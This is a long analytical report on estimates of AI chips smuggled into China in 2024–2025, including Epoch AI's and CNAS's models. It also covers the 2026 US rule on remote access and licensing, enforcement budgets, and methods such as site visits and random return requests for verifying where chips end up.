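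Both estimates come from Monte Carlo simulations. The analysts give each uncertain input a range of plausible values, and a computer picks one value at random from each range, calculates the total and repeats this many thousands of times. The median is the middle result, and the 90% interval leaves out the lowest 5% and the highest 5% of results. The interval shows how unsure the analysts were about their inputs, unlike the margin of error in an opinion poll, which comes from sampling people at random. Running more simulations will not correct the estimate if the analysts set the ranges too low.

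### From alleged cases to a total

Epoch AI lists 12 alleged cases from 2024 and 2025 that add up to about 282,000 H100e. The Super Micro case (141,000) and Megaspeed's missing chips (111,000) make up 89% of that total. Most of the allegations have not been proved in court. The Texas relabelling case, in which a company pleaded guilty, accounts for only 1,776 H100s.

The Super Micro figure may be too high. Epoch AI assumes that the $2.5 billion order contained about 80,000 chips, half of them B200s, or $31,250 per chip. The servers in the Californian and Taiwanese criminal cases cost about $35,000 per H100 and $67,500 per Blackwell chip. At those prices, an order split evenly between H100s and Blackwells would contain about 49,000 chips, or 85,000 H100e if each Blackwell counts as 2.5. The Taiwanese servers reportedly held B300s, which are more expensive than B200s, so the true number is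 probably between the two estimates.

The simplest way to get from the allegations to a total is

alleged chips × share of the allegations that is accurate ÷ detection rate.

The detection rate is the share of all smuggled chips that appears in public cases or reports. Epoch AI assumes that reports are about 80% accurate and that the detection rate is about 25%, which gives

282,000 × 0.8 / 0.25 ≈ 900,000 H100e.

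Its own diversion median is much lower, 530,000, mainly because it also allows for chips that never reached China. It assumes that between half and all of the Super Micro order got there, and between none and all of Megaspeed's missing chips. With the midpoints of those ranges, the starting figure falls to

0.75 × 141,000 + 0.5 × 111,000 + 30,000 ≈ 191,000 H100e.

The table shows how much the answer depends on the detection rate, with and without this second discount.

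| Detection rate | Accuracy discount only | Accuracy and arrival discounts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.3 million | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 900,000 | 610,000 |
| 60% | 380,000 | 255,000 |
| 80% | 280,000 | 190,000 |

The 90% interval for Epoch AI's diversion estimate is 180,000 to 1.6 million, almost the same as the range in the last column. Most of the interval's width therefore comes from uncertainty about the detection rate. The remaining difference between 610,000 and 530,000 presumably comes from the shapes of the ranges in the simulation, which midpoints do not capture.

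Epoch AI also gives two ranges for the detection rate, a 90% range of 10% to 80% in the main text and 10% to 60% in a footnote. The medians are nearly identical, so the choice of range hardly affects the central estimate, but the 80% upper limit allows a lower total. The published lower end of 180,000 fits the 80% limit better, but this doesn't establish which range Epoch AI used, because the other inputs also widen the interval.

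### Where the detection rate comes from

Nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling. Epoch AI was influenced by estimates that authorities detect about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud. It argues that the rate should be higher than for drugs, because investigators who catch a repeat smuggler can often trace the earlier shipments. This argument is reasonable, but it relies on analogy. A tax authority can audit a random sample of returns to learn how much evasion it usually misses, but nobody has done the equivalent for chip buyers.

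A single rate for every case is also doubtful, because large schemes are easier to find than small ones. Suppose investigators detect 60% of the chips in schemes as large as the top two and 10% of the rest (both rates are invented). The total is then

161,000 × 0.8 / 0.6 + 30,000 × 0.8 / 0.1 ≈ 455,000 H100e.

More than half of it comes from the ten small cases, which supply only a tenth of the alleged chips. The estimate would also magnify any double counting among the cases. At a 25% detection rate, each alleged chip adds 3.2 to the total, so if a broker's 2,000 chips were also part of a larger scheme on the list, counting them twice would inflate the total by 6,400.

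New cases have come out since April. The $300 million of servers in the Earthmade indictment would contain at most about 8,500 H100s. *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal for chips that report their own location, notes that some of these servers allegedly held weaker chips. The Taiwanese case adds about 1,500 H100e. Together, the two cases would raise the alleged total by less than 4%.

In November, The Information reported that Alice Huang had helped move 240,000 restricted chips into China, mostly H100s and H200s, according to Tom's Hardware's *Alice Huang reportedly instrumental in securing over $7.5 billion of Nvidia AI*. Epoch AI had allowed for at most 50,000 from Megaspeed, but the new figure covers a wider network, including purchases by Shanghai Century Litong, a data centre operator linked to Huang's family. The allegation is unproved, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The associated $7.5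 billion comes to exactly $31,250 a chip, so someone may have calculated one number from the other using an assumed price.

Public documents support only a small part of the 240,000 estimate. Reuters examined filings in a credit registry run by China's central bank and found that companies linked to Alice Huang had raised money against up to 764 servers and computing modules (The Korea Times, *Alice Huang-linked firms listed $270 mil. in AI servers in China*, 2026). At eight chips each, those would hold up to about 6,100 chips, or 2.5% of 240,000. One entry lists 1,024 chips with a combined speed of 989 petaflops, or about 970 trillion operations a second per chip. That speed fits the H100 and H200, but also the H800, which Nvidia sold to China legally until late 2023. The Korea Times notes that the records do not establish that the chips were banned or show how they entered the country.

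If the 240,000 figure is right, an analyst who adds it to the list should also raise the 25% detection rate. Keeping the rate fixed would raise the estimated total by about 770,000, even though exposing a hidden scheme doesn't put any more chips in China and the original estimate already allowed for hidden schemes. The total should go up only if the new scheme is larger than the analyst had thought likely, which is arguably true here.

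### Multiplying dealers by sales

The resale estimate builds on the 2025 CNAS report that also counted online listings. CNAS started from the roughly 70 sellers that The Wall Street Journal had found. It assumed that the true number was between 38 and 150 and that each sold between 17 and 1,000 chips a month, or 204 to 12,000 a year. Because these ranges are so wide, the right midpoint is the geometric mean, which is the square root of the product of the two ends. That gives about 75 sellers with about 1,600 chips each, or nearly 120,000 chips in 2024.

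CNAS's published median is slightly higher, at about 140,000, partly because it also considered a second method, in which real cloud companies order in bulk and send some of the chips to China. It assumed one to ten such companies, each ordering 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and diverting 40% to 99% of them. The geometric midpoints of these ranges give about 63,000 chips. But CNAS thought there was only about a 20% chance that smugglers were using this method on a large scale in 2024. The two cases that now dominate Epoch AI's list each involve large orders by a single company.

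The uncertainty extends much further above the estimate of 120,000 chips than below it because the inputs are multiplied together. A sixfold error would put the true number at 20,000 or 720,000, which is 100,000 below the estimate or 600,000 above it. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives the 90% interval from CNAS's model as about 17,500 to 780,000 chips, roughly a factor of six or seven in each direction.

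The weakest input is the number of chips each dealer sells per year. CNAS's tally of news reports suggested an average of only about 200, the bottom of its range. At that average, 75 dealers would sell 15,000 chips a year. CNAS set the rest of its range higher because some reported transactions involved 2,000 to 4,800 chips, and because the most professional smugglers may avoid reporters. This is plausible, but it means that most of the estimated volume comes from an assumption about large dealers rather than from documented typical sales.

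Epoch AI widened its range for the number of dealers in 2025 to between 20 and 200. For the months when the US government restricted the H20, it assumed that a few dealers could sell at a rate of up to 40,000 chips a year, to account for the Chinese reseller that reportedly sold almost $400 million of hardware. It also added an assumption that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through dealers whom reporters could find, and scaled up the result to include the rest. The median resale estimate for both years is 700,000 H100e, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

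### Why two estimates are not twice the evidence

Epoch AI combined the estimates by averaging random draws from each, with more weight on diversion. The result has a narrower interval than either estimate because a low draw from one is often averaged with a high draw from the other. The combined median of 660,000 is closer to the resale figure despite the weighting, because both distributions have long upper tails and averaging draws from them raises the median.

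This narrowing is justified only if the errors in the two estimates are independent, and they are only partly so. Five of the sources on the diversion list, including brokers who described deals of 2,400 and 4,800 chips, also appear on the resale list. The $1 billion of sales reported by the Financial Times, which informed the resale estimate, may include Super Micro servers that prosecutors count as diverted. The overlap does not double-count chips in the combined total, because Epoch AI averages the two estimates instead of adding them. But if a broker on both lists exaggerated, both estimates are too high.

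If the errors are independent, combining the two published distributions with a 60% weight on diversion gives a median of about 660,000 and an interval of about 290,000 to 1.5 million, very close to Epoch AI's result. If the errors moved completely together, the median would be about 600,000 and the interval about 200,000 to 1.9 million. Given the overlap, the right interval is somewhere between these two, so the published one is probably a bit too narrow.

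### How the published estimates compare

The table gives medians with 90% intervals. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from CNAS and estimated only 2025 itself.

| | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, chips | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | From CNAS | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| 2025, chips | None | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| 2024, H100e | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 140,000 | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
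| 2025, H100e | None | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) |
| Both years, H100e | None | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The estimates are closer in chips than in H100e because the analysts assumed different mixes of chip models. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed that about 83% of the chips were H100s or H200s, while CNAS assumed 67%, with the rest mostly slower A100s. For 2025, Epoch AI assumed that about half were Blackwells, so its median estimate of computing power triples between the two years while its median number of chips rises by two thirds.

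ChinaTalk's total contains two shortcuts. It counts CNAS's 140,000 chips as 140,000 H100e, although a third were assumed to be A100s, which overstates 2024 by about 37,000. It also adds the two years' lower ends and upper ends to get its cumulative interval, which makes the interval too wide unless both years are extreme in the same direction. Such models are also sensitive to a single case. The article's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after the Super Micro indictment.

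The three estimates do little to confirm one another because ChinaTalk relies on CNAS for 2024, Epoch AI adapted CNAS's resale model, and all three draw on the same few newspaper investigations.

An earlier forecast was far too low. In October 2023, Grunewald and Aird estimated that smugglers could bring around 5,500 advanced chips into China in 2025 if they tried to operate on a large scale, with a 95% interval of 150 to 200,000. The servers allegedly sent to China in three weeks of the Super Micro scheme would alone contain 7,500 to 14,500 chips. Both later median estimates for 2025 are above the 2023 forecast's upper bound of 200,000.

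*Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs*, from Tom's Hardware, reports the highest recent estimate: SemiAnalysis believes that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware has reached China. SemiAnalysis also believes that the Commerce Department has reached a similar conclusion. SemiAnalysis did not publish a chip count, but Tom's Hardware divided the 1.5 gigawatts by the power rating of the chips alone and got 2.1 million H200s or 1.5 million B200s. If the 1.5 gigawatts refers to whole servers, the result is 1.2 million H200s or 840,000 B200s. If it also includes 30% for cooling and losses, the result is 900,000 H200s or 650,000 B200s. These counts range from 900,000 to 3.75 million H100e. The estimate could therefore agree with Epoch AI's upper range, especially since it may include chips that arrived in 2026.

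Fernholz, in *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China's most powerful AI models*, credits Epoch AI with an estimate of about two million smuggled chips in 2024 and 2025. This number should also be treated with caution because it does not match Epoch AI's April report, which gives a median of 466,000 chips and an upper end of 1.1 million.

Nvidia says smuggling is insignificant. A spokesperson quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* said that recent court cases involved less than half of one percent of controlled US products, "a drop in the bucket". But court cases cover only smuggling that prosecutors have found and charged. If they represent a quarter of the total, smuggling could involve up to 2% of controlled products, not far from Epoch AI's figure of 3% of world computing power.

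### The share of China's computing power

Published estimates of the smuggled share range from about a tenth to a third, mostly because they measure different things. CNAS estimated that smuggled chips made up 10% of the training capacity China acquired in 2024, with a range of 1% to 40%, and 6% of its capacity for running finished models. Epoch AI compares all smuggled chips with all AI chips in China at the end of 2025, and its interval implies a share of about a fifth to more than half.

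ChinaTalk counts the computing power available to Chinese companies, including what they rent abroad:

| Source | H100e |
|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 |
| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 |
| Remote access | 1,026,000 |
| Total | about 2.8 million |

Smuggled chips are 16% of this total but 25% of the chips inside China. About 700,000 of the 904,000 H100e of Chinese-designed chips are Huawei Ascends, and the dies that TSMC made for Sophgo could have gone into nearly all of them. If they did, smuggled chips and Ascends with TSMC dies would together make up about 63% of the computing power inside China. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate leaves out both these dies and remote access, so it does not cover all circumvention even if it is accurate.

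The shares also go out of date quickly. In November 2026, ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* put remote access at about a fifth of China's computing power, down from more than a third in April. It put the rented chips at roughly 1.2 million H100 equivalents (H100e), so renting had not shrunk. These figures imply a total of about 6 million H100e in ChinaTalk's new model, twice the earlier total.

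A companion article to ChinaTalk's April count estimated China's total computing power from how much it needed to train and run its models, and also arrived at about 2.8 million H100e. The two authors worked separately, so the agreement is some evidence for the total. It is only weak evidence about smuggling, because an error of 300,000 in the number of smuggled chips would be easy to miss when the interval for the total is 1.8 to 4.8 million.

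Subtracting the other sources from an official total has the same problem. A reader commenting on the ChinaTalk article cites a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If that means 16-bit operations, it equals about 1.6 million H100e. Subtracting ChinaTalk's estimates of legal imports and Chinese-designed chips leaves about 240,000 H100e for smuggling. But the 90% interval for Chinese-designed chips alone is 560,000 to 1.1 million, so the remainder could be from about 50,000 to 590,000. Companies may also not have reported their smuggled chips.

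### Data that would narrow the range

The quickest way to narrow the estimate would be to find out where Megaspeed's missing chips went. At a 25% detection rate, the simple diversion estimate falls from 610,000 to about 430,000 H100e if none of those chips went to China, and rises to 790,000 if all of them did. Nvidia and the Commerce Department may already have most of the records needed to trace them. A count of the chips in the Super Micro order, broken down by model, would remove another large uncertainty.

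Investigators could use serial numbers to measure the detection rate directly. They would take a random sample of restricted servers in China, ask the manufacturers to identify each one's buyer, and count how many came from schemes that were already public. If 25 out of 100 did, the detection rate would be about 25%, with a 95% interval of roughly 16% to 34%. The diversion estimate would then be between about 450,000 and 960,000 H100e before allowing for the other uncertainties, a much narrower range than the current one.

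Getting such a sample would be hard, and manufacturers may refuse to name their customers, as Gigabyte did over the GB300 rack in Shanghai. Loan filings list some serial numbers, but only for hardware that companies have borrowed against. Since the 72 chips in a rack usually have the same history, a rack should count as one observation.

The sales ledgers of a few dealers, including some small ones, would improve the resale estimate most. The highest assumed value for a dealer's annual sales is almost 60 times the lowest, compared with four times for the number of dealers in 2024, so another survey of online shops would help much less. CNAS has proposed that owners outside the United States report to BIS when more than 100 controlled chips move or change hands within three months. Smugglers would presumably not report honestly, but investigators could compare the reports with what they find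 on site.

Evidence from AI models would help less. Fernholz reports that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, analysed the published weights of leading Chinese models and found signs that developers had trained them on Blackwell chips. The weights can reveal the type of chip but not its location, because the signs are the same whether a Blackwell is in Malaysia or Shanghai.

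## How governments responded: licences, blacklists and penalties

Besides using smuggled chips, Chinese companies rent computing power abroad, which the controls were also meant to prevent. ChinaTalk estimated in November 2026 that foreign data centres renting to them held another 1.2 million H100e. American officials had done little to restrict this trade until that month. The BIS rule that took effect on 19 November, mentioned above for its foundry provisions, requires licences for large-scale renting to Chinese companies and adds licence requirements for chips going to five countries.

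According to BIS (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed the bureau to issue it. The law firm WilmerHale takes this unusual statement as a sign of a split inside the government (*US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). Wright relays reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had accused Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick of leniency towards smuggling (*Trump Admin Moves to Strangle China's Remote Access to American AI Chips*, 2026). Lutnick answered that tighter restrictions on Nvidia could escalate the trade war with China.

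### Renting more than 12 million TPP

A seller now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre outside the United States if it knows that the data centre gives, or will give, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to certain customers. These customers are companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. BIS reviews the applications case by case.

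National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) converts the threshold into hardware. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so

12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s,

or 95 eight-chip servers. With newer chips, 334 B200s or four GB300 racks are enough. Ninety-five H100 servers draw about 1 megawatt before cooling, whereas BIS's May 2025 guidance had directed exporters' attention to data centres above 10 megawatts. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have let each customer buy more than twice as much computing power every year without a licence.

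BIS adds up what all these customers receive at one data centre or across "linked data centres", which are separate sites that share resources and workloads as a unified whole. DeepSeek, for example, trained V3 on 2,048 H800s. These chips match the H100's processing speed, so together they reach about 2.7 times the threshold of 12 million TPP. If a company split them evenly across three separate sites, each site would stay below the threshold. But to train one model on all of them, the company would have to link the sites, and BIS would then count them as one.

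Running finished models is easier to split across sites, because each site can serve its own users. But Chinese customers would need almost 1,600 unlinked data centres to keep all 1.2 million rented H100e under the threshold. Splitting could therefore protect a medium-sized developer but not the trade as a whole.

The control also applies after the chips are delivered. A Malaysian data centre that replaces its European customers with Chinese ones needs a licence for the change, even if it had no part in importing the servers. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that the licence requirement extends to indirect access, such as a Chinese company hiring a Singaporean firm to train a model for it.

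If the supplier reports the arrangement, BIS exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social media companies use to rank products or posts. The system must do nothing else and may not generate text, images or software. This would be hard to check and would require an inspector to examine the work the chips were doing, since the same servers could rank videos by day and train a language model at night.

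Data centres that already supply a "significant" volume of computing power to these customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS did not define "significant", but A&O Shearman thinks it reasonable to assume that anything above 12 million TPP qualifies. The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Chinese AI companies were trying to secure capacity abroad before the rule arrived. A jump in overseas rentals in early November could therefore reflect expectations of a new rule, and is weak evidence of anything else.

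The rule covers exports and transfers in foreign countries, so it does not stop a Chinese company from renting any amount of computing power on chips installed in the United States.

### Was renting ever legal?

BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to export controls, because the provider ships nothing to the user. It also supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would give it authority over cloud services. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, but it has not become law. WilmerHale doubts whether BIS has the legal authority for every part of the new rule without the Act. A company that challenges the rule in court could use BIS's earlier advice as evidence.

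BIS nevertheless maintains that some renting has been illegal since October 2023. The rule it issued then required a licence for chips "for an entity" with a Chinese headquarters or parent. BIS now says the requirement covered any data centre where such a company was the "exclusive or primary" remote user, with more than 50% of the computing power. It advises violators to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's assertions about past deployments "contestable". If BIS is right, some of the Malaysian rentals that both sides treated as lawful were violations.

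Nvidia's quota limits Chinese customers to 49% of its cloud partners' new business. That is just under the 50% line but does not satisfy the new test. In a data centre with 10,000 H100s, 49% is 4,900 chips, more than six times the new threshold.

### Licences for five countries

The second part of the rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their use. When officials review an application, they consider how effective the country's export controls are and how well it cooperates with the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS also threatens import restrictions and tougher licensing for countries that tolerate evasion.

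Companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt from this requirement, but not from the one on renting. Their suppliers must file monthly reports with BIS that list the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any further end users, the product and the quantity, according to National Law Review (2026). These reports would be much better evidence than Nvidia's revenue table, but they are not public.

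The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases both involved these countries. Under the new rule, BIS would have received licence applications for OBON's servers in Thailand and Megaspeed's in Malaysia. BIS could then have added up one buyer's orders from several sellers, which no single seller can do. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) objects that BIS gave no country-by-country evidence for its list. The public cases support the choice of Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand fairly well, but none described here involves Brazil.

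BIS can also act against individual companies by blacklisting them, as it did with Megaspeed, or by sending an "is informed" letter, which tells a company that it needs a licence for particular goods or customers. A blacklist covers only the companies BIS has found, and a shell company like Swiftdata, Megaspeed's owner, can be only weeks old. BIS can send the letters privately, so when a supplier suddenly drops a customer, outside analysts may not be able to tell whether it found something suspicious or just received a letter.

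### Warning signs that became legal duties

The rule turns several of the signs investigators look for into conditions of sale. The last column lists ways a determined buyer could respond.

| Sign | What the law now requires | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer is in a country with known diversion | A licence for the five countries, unless the recipient is American | Buy through a sixth country or a front with an American headquarters |
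| The data centre's customers have Chinese owners | The seller must obtain the data centre's checks on its customers' ownership and control | Use a nominee owner or a spin-off |
| The data centre will not identify its customers | The seller is presumed to know of a violation unless it resolves the matter first | Provide a false customer list |
| Chinese customers use much of the capacity | A licence above 12 million TPP | Divide the rentals among unlinked sites, or describe the work as a recommender system |

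It may not be hard to route chips through a country outside the five that the rule covers. Before the rule was published, The Information reported that it would also cover Norway and South Africa, but neither is on the final list. BIS can add countries later, but it would first have to notice that chips were going there.

Refusing to name customers used to be a poor indicator of circumvention because honest data centres also refused. Most Malaysian operators are bound by confidentiality agreements, according to an analyst cited in The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). Now even an honest operator that refuses may lose its supply of chips, so most honest and dishonest operators will presumably answer.

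To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose again that 50 of 1,000 large buyers divert chips. Before the rule, 80% of the diverters and 60% of the honest buyers refuse to name their customers, so 40 of the 610 buyers who refuse are diverters, or about 7%. After the rule, the rates fall to 20% and 5%, so 10 of the roughly 58 who refuse are diverters, or about 17%. Each refusal is now stronger evidence of diversion, but 40 of the 50 diverters hand over a customer list and no longer stand out.

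The rule therefore works only if someone checks the lists. A false customer list is easier to make than the false leases and dummy servers that prosecutors allege in the Super Micro case. Sellers can compare customer names with company registers and payments, but a colocation operator, which rents out space and power for other people's servers, may not know who uses the computing power.

### Money, staff and fines

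BIS enforces these controls with a small budget. GAO, Congress's audit office, found that the bureau's funding roughly doubled between fiscal 2013 and 2024, while its funded positions rose from 403 to 585. GAO also found that BIS had no long-term plan for how many staff it needs.

For fiscal 2026, BIS (2025) asked for $303 million, partly to hire more agents and more than double the number of export control officers it posts abroad. Congress gave it $235 million. For fiscal 2027, the bureau has requested $450 million and 1,077 positions, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*. The request includes 290 more enforcement agents, 57 positions for generating leads and prosecuting cases, and 38 engineers. Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027* describes the 1,077 positions as additional, but that appears to be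 the bureau's total. If Congress granted the same share of the request as it did for 2026, BIS would get about $349 million.

The bureau made the request in April, seven months before the new rule added to its work. Its officials will have to handle licence applications for five more countries, applications from existing data centres and the monthly reports. According to Sheppard Mullin's *More Guards, No Guides*, almost all of the proposed increase is for enforcement rather than licensing support. A shortage of licensing officers would delay honest buyers more than smugglers, because smugglers don't apply for licences.

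Lutnick told a House subcommittee that the new agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). The agents and their support staff would cost nearly $152 million, so a penalty like the $252.5 million one against Applied Materials would cover more than a year. But such penalties are rare. The Applied Materials case concerned chipmaking machines, and BIS has not announced a comparable penalty over diverted AI chips. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler (2026) called penalties before the Trump administration "anemic", although Seagate's $300 million penalty came in 2023, under President Biden.

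Fines alone are also unlikely to deter smugglers at current prices. With the maximum penalty of twice the transaction's value, a $550,000 server and a one-in-four chance of getting caught, the expected fine is

0.25 × 2 × $550,000 = $275,000.

That would have wiped out the profit from the $70,000 price gap of late 2025, but not from the gap of almost $2.5 million a year later. Even if a fine of $1.1 million were certain, it would leave well over half of the later gap. However, asking prices may exaggerate that gap, and several middlemen have to share it. Prison sentences and the loss of supply should matter more, at least to people and companies that American authorities can reach.

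### Malaysia, Singapore and Taiwan

Malaysia plans to collect some of the information that outside analysts have had to estimate. On 12 November 2026 its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said a new law would make data centres disclose their electricity use and the number of AI chips they import. He said the government needed to know who was behind each data centre and where it was. According to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026), 55 of the country's 117 approved data centre projects were operating.

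Johari also said some parties had rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported chips and later re-exported them. This is a minister's statement rather than a court finding, but it describes the same route that American prosecutors allege in Thailand. He first said the government had no plans to investigate Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, but less than two weeks later he said agencies were checking the company. He referred questions about a police investigation to the home minister. Megaspeed said it took its obligations under US export controls "extremely seriously".

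Power readings will help only with large discrepancies. Suppose a data centre declares 8,000 H100s, which draw up to 10.2 megawatts in 1,000 servers. If the meter shows 1 megawatt, most of the chips are idle or missing. A reading of about 7.7 megawatts is ambiguous, because it could mean that all 8,000 chips are running at three quarters of full power or that 6,000 are running at full power and 2,000 are missing. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* raises the same problem and notes that the minister did not announce physical inspections. He also did not say whether operators would have to report models and serial numbers, which would make individual machines traceable.

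Another part of the plan may help by accident. Operators will have to pay for all the electricity capacity they reserve, even if they don't use it. Honest companies will probably then reserve closer to what they need, and a front company would have to pay for unused capacity to look like a large data centre.

These measures will not produce data soon. Malaysia's digital ministry expects to introduce its data centre bill in 2027, and in late November the trade ministry still had no details of operators' Chinese customers. The disclosure duty will cover only chips subject to US controls. Malaysia has separately controlled the movement of US-made AI chips since 2025, according to Reuters, and the trade ministry has told operators that the US rule is already in force.

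Singapore and Taiwan have relied more on criminal investigations, such as Singapore's inquiry into Megaspeed and Taiwan's indictment over 74 servers. These investigations can lead to punishment for people American courts cannot reach, but they begin after someone has found a suspicious shipment. Malaysia's disclosures could help to find such shipments.

### The dispute over tighter controls

Jack Burnham of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies argues that new rules will fail without more investigators. In CyberScoop's *We’re only seeing the tip of the chip-smuggling iceberg* (2026), he contrasts the $122 million the US government spent on policing export controls in 2025 with the $2.5 billion Super Micro case. He also wants checks to begin earlier, because export law does not prevent a Chinese company from buying chips inside the United States, and prosecutors often have to wait until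 a smuggler tries to ship them. He adds that the government should not drop prosecutions in exchange for trade concessions from Beijing.

The main cases support the argument for better enforcement of existing rules. Super Micro's compliance staff and the Commerce Department both had suspicions in 2024, and the law already prohibited what prosecutors allege in the Super Micro case and what investigators suspect of Megaspeed. Authorities could have acted on either case without stricter rules, though a licence requirement might have brought the orders to BIS's attention sooner.

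Nvidia lobbied against the remote access rule, arguing that it would backfire on the United States. The broader argument is that buyers who cannot get American chips will buy Chinese ones instead, funding their improvement. Wright notes that the administration is trying to increase foreign use of American AI and reportedly plans to name Nvidia a "national champion", a status that could bring it faster export licences.

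Nvidia has a lot of money at stake. At the server prices in the Californian and Taiwanese cases, 1.2 million H100e of rented hardware cost roughly $32 billion to $42 billion, depending on the model. Nvidia's loss should be much smaller, because the chips are already sold, other customers can rent them, and the company has recently had trouble making enough to meet demand.

Other companies have more reason to complain about the burden. Data centres with no Chinese customers must now prove this to their suppliers, and those in the five countries must wait for licences unless they are American. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data centre investment since 2021, and analysts quoted in CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) warn that closer scrutiny could slow the industry's growth. The chip industry's trade association also opposes the Chip Security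 Act, a bill that would require chips to report their location.

Huawei probably cannot make enough chips in the short run to replace the rented servers, so some customers are more likely to look for smuggled ones. That would make circumvention harder to measure, because a server that a Chinese company rents in Johor appears in Malaysian import records and uses power in a known building, while a smuggler has a strong incentive to keep the same server out of the records.

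## Checking where chips are after they are sold

A jump in orders or a data centre with too little power can suggest which customers to investigate, but someone still has to check whether the chips are there. Avellar and Grunewald compare ten ways to do this that BIS, exporters or outside auditors could introduce within about a year. They rate each method by how reliably it would catch well-funded, state-linked organisations, companies that buy through shell companies, and brokers whose business is supplying prohibited buyers. A method rated "high" is hard for any of these to evade, while an opponent with moderate resources could defeat one rated "low".

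| Method | Effectiveness | Access needed | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing chips through shipping documents | Low | Not invasive | Documents can be forged |
| Visiting the site | High | Invasive | Takes a lot of staff time |
| Fixed cameras | Medium | Relatively invasive, for set-up only | Video can be faked |
| Video tour directed by an auditor | Medium | Relatively invasive | Video can be faked |
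| Random return requests | High | Relatively invasive | Needs a chip registry and trained staff abroad |
| Timing a chip's reply | High | Not invasive | Works only once the chip is installed and online |
| Stronger checks on buyers | Medium | Not invasive | Cannot follow chips after the sale |
| Audits of those checks | Medium | Not invasive | Sellers may leave a customer out |
| Comparing declared use with the buyer's business | Low | Not invasive | A front can have a plausible business |
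| Audits of rented computing power | Medium | Relatively invasive | Customers can use several providers |

The ratings are the two researchers' judgement rather than test results, and Grunewald had already helped propose return requests in an earlier paper.

### Documents, visits and cameras

In document tracing, an auditor picks a random sample of chips and uses contracts, bills of lading and warehouse records to follow each one from the manufacturer to the data centre. This becomes impractical once a foreign reseller owns the chips. Avellar and Grunewald think the method is mainly useful for confirming that American companies are not selling directly to prohibited customers. It would probably have missed the scheme alleged in the Super Micro case, in which the servers went to the declared buyer before leaving for China.

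On a site visit, inspectors compare the serial numbers of a random sample of chips with a list of the chips that should be there. Checking labels is not enough to rule out fakes, since the Super Micro defendants allegedly put labels on replicas. Avellar and Grunewald recommend testing whether the machines work and checking the identity of everyone present, because one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Inspectors can also switch a chip on and verify its identity using a cryptographic key stored inside it, a test that a replica cannot pass.

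BIS does not have the staff to visit every large customer, so Avellar and Grunewald propose letting it accredit private auditors. No such system exists yet. Auditors could work partly by video, either through fixed cameras like those the International Atomic Energy Agency uses at nuclear sites, or by directing an employee walking around with a camera. AI can now generate convincing live video, so the auditor should make unpredictable requests, such as asking the employee to open a particular rack or hold up a code.

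The IAEA's history also shows that inspectors can miss what they aren't told about. In the late 1980s its inspectors concentrated on the facilities Iraq had declared, which contributed to their failure to detect the country's secret nuclear weapons programme. Similarly, an inspector who finds all 8,000 chips on a customer's list learns nothing about another 2,000 that the customer left off. The list therefore has to come from the sellers and combine the sales of all of them.

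### Asking for a chip back

In a random return request, BIS picks chips at random by serial number and tells their owners to send them to a nearby American embassy, consulate or trade office within 24 to 48 hours. Staff check the chips and return them. The deadline is short so that owners have little time to bring a chip back from another country.

If a share p of a customer's chips is missing and BIS requests n of them, the probability that at least one request fails is

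1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Bloomberg's and Nvidia's counts suggest that about 37% of Megaspeed's imported chips were unaccounted for. If those chips were missing, five requests, each to check a randomly chosen chip, would have had about a 90% chance (1 − 0.63⁵) of finding at least one missing. If only 5% of the chips are missing, BIS needs about 45 requests for the same chance, and if 1% are missing, it needs about 230. These numbers hardly depend on how many chips the customer has. For a company with 136,000 chips, 5% is 6,800 chips, and 45 requests would still probably reveal that some were missing.

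Return requests would have suited the Megaspeed case particularly well. Nvidia's visitors could not tell whether the chips they had not found were in storage or in China, and a company can send back a chip that is in storage.

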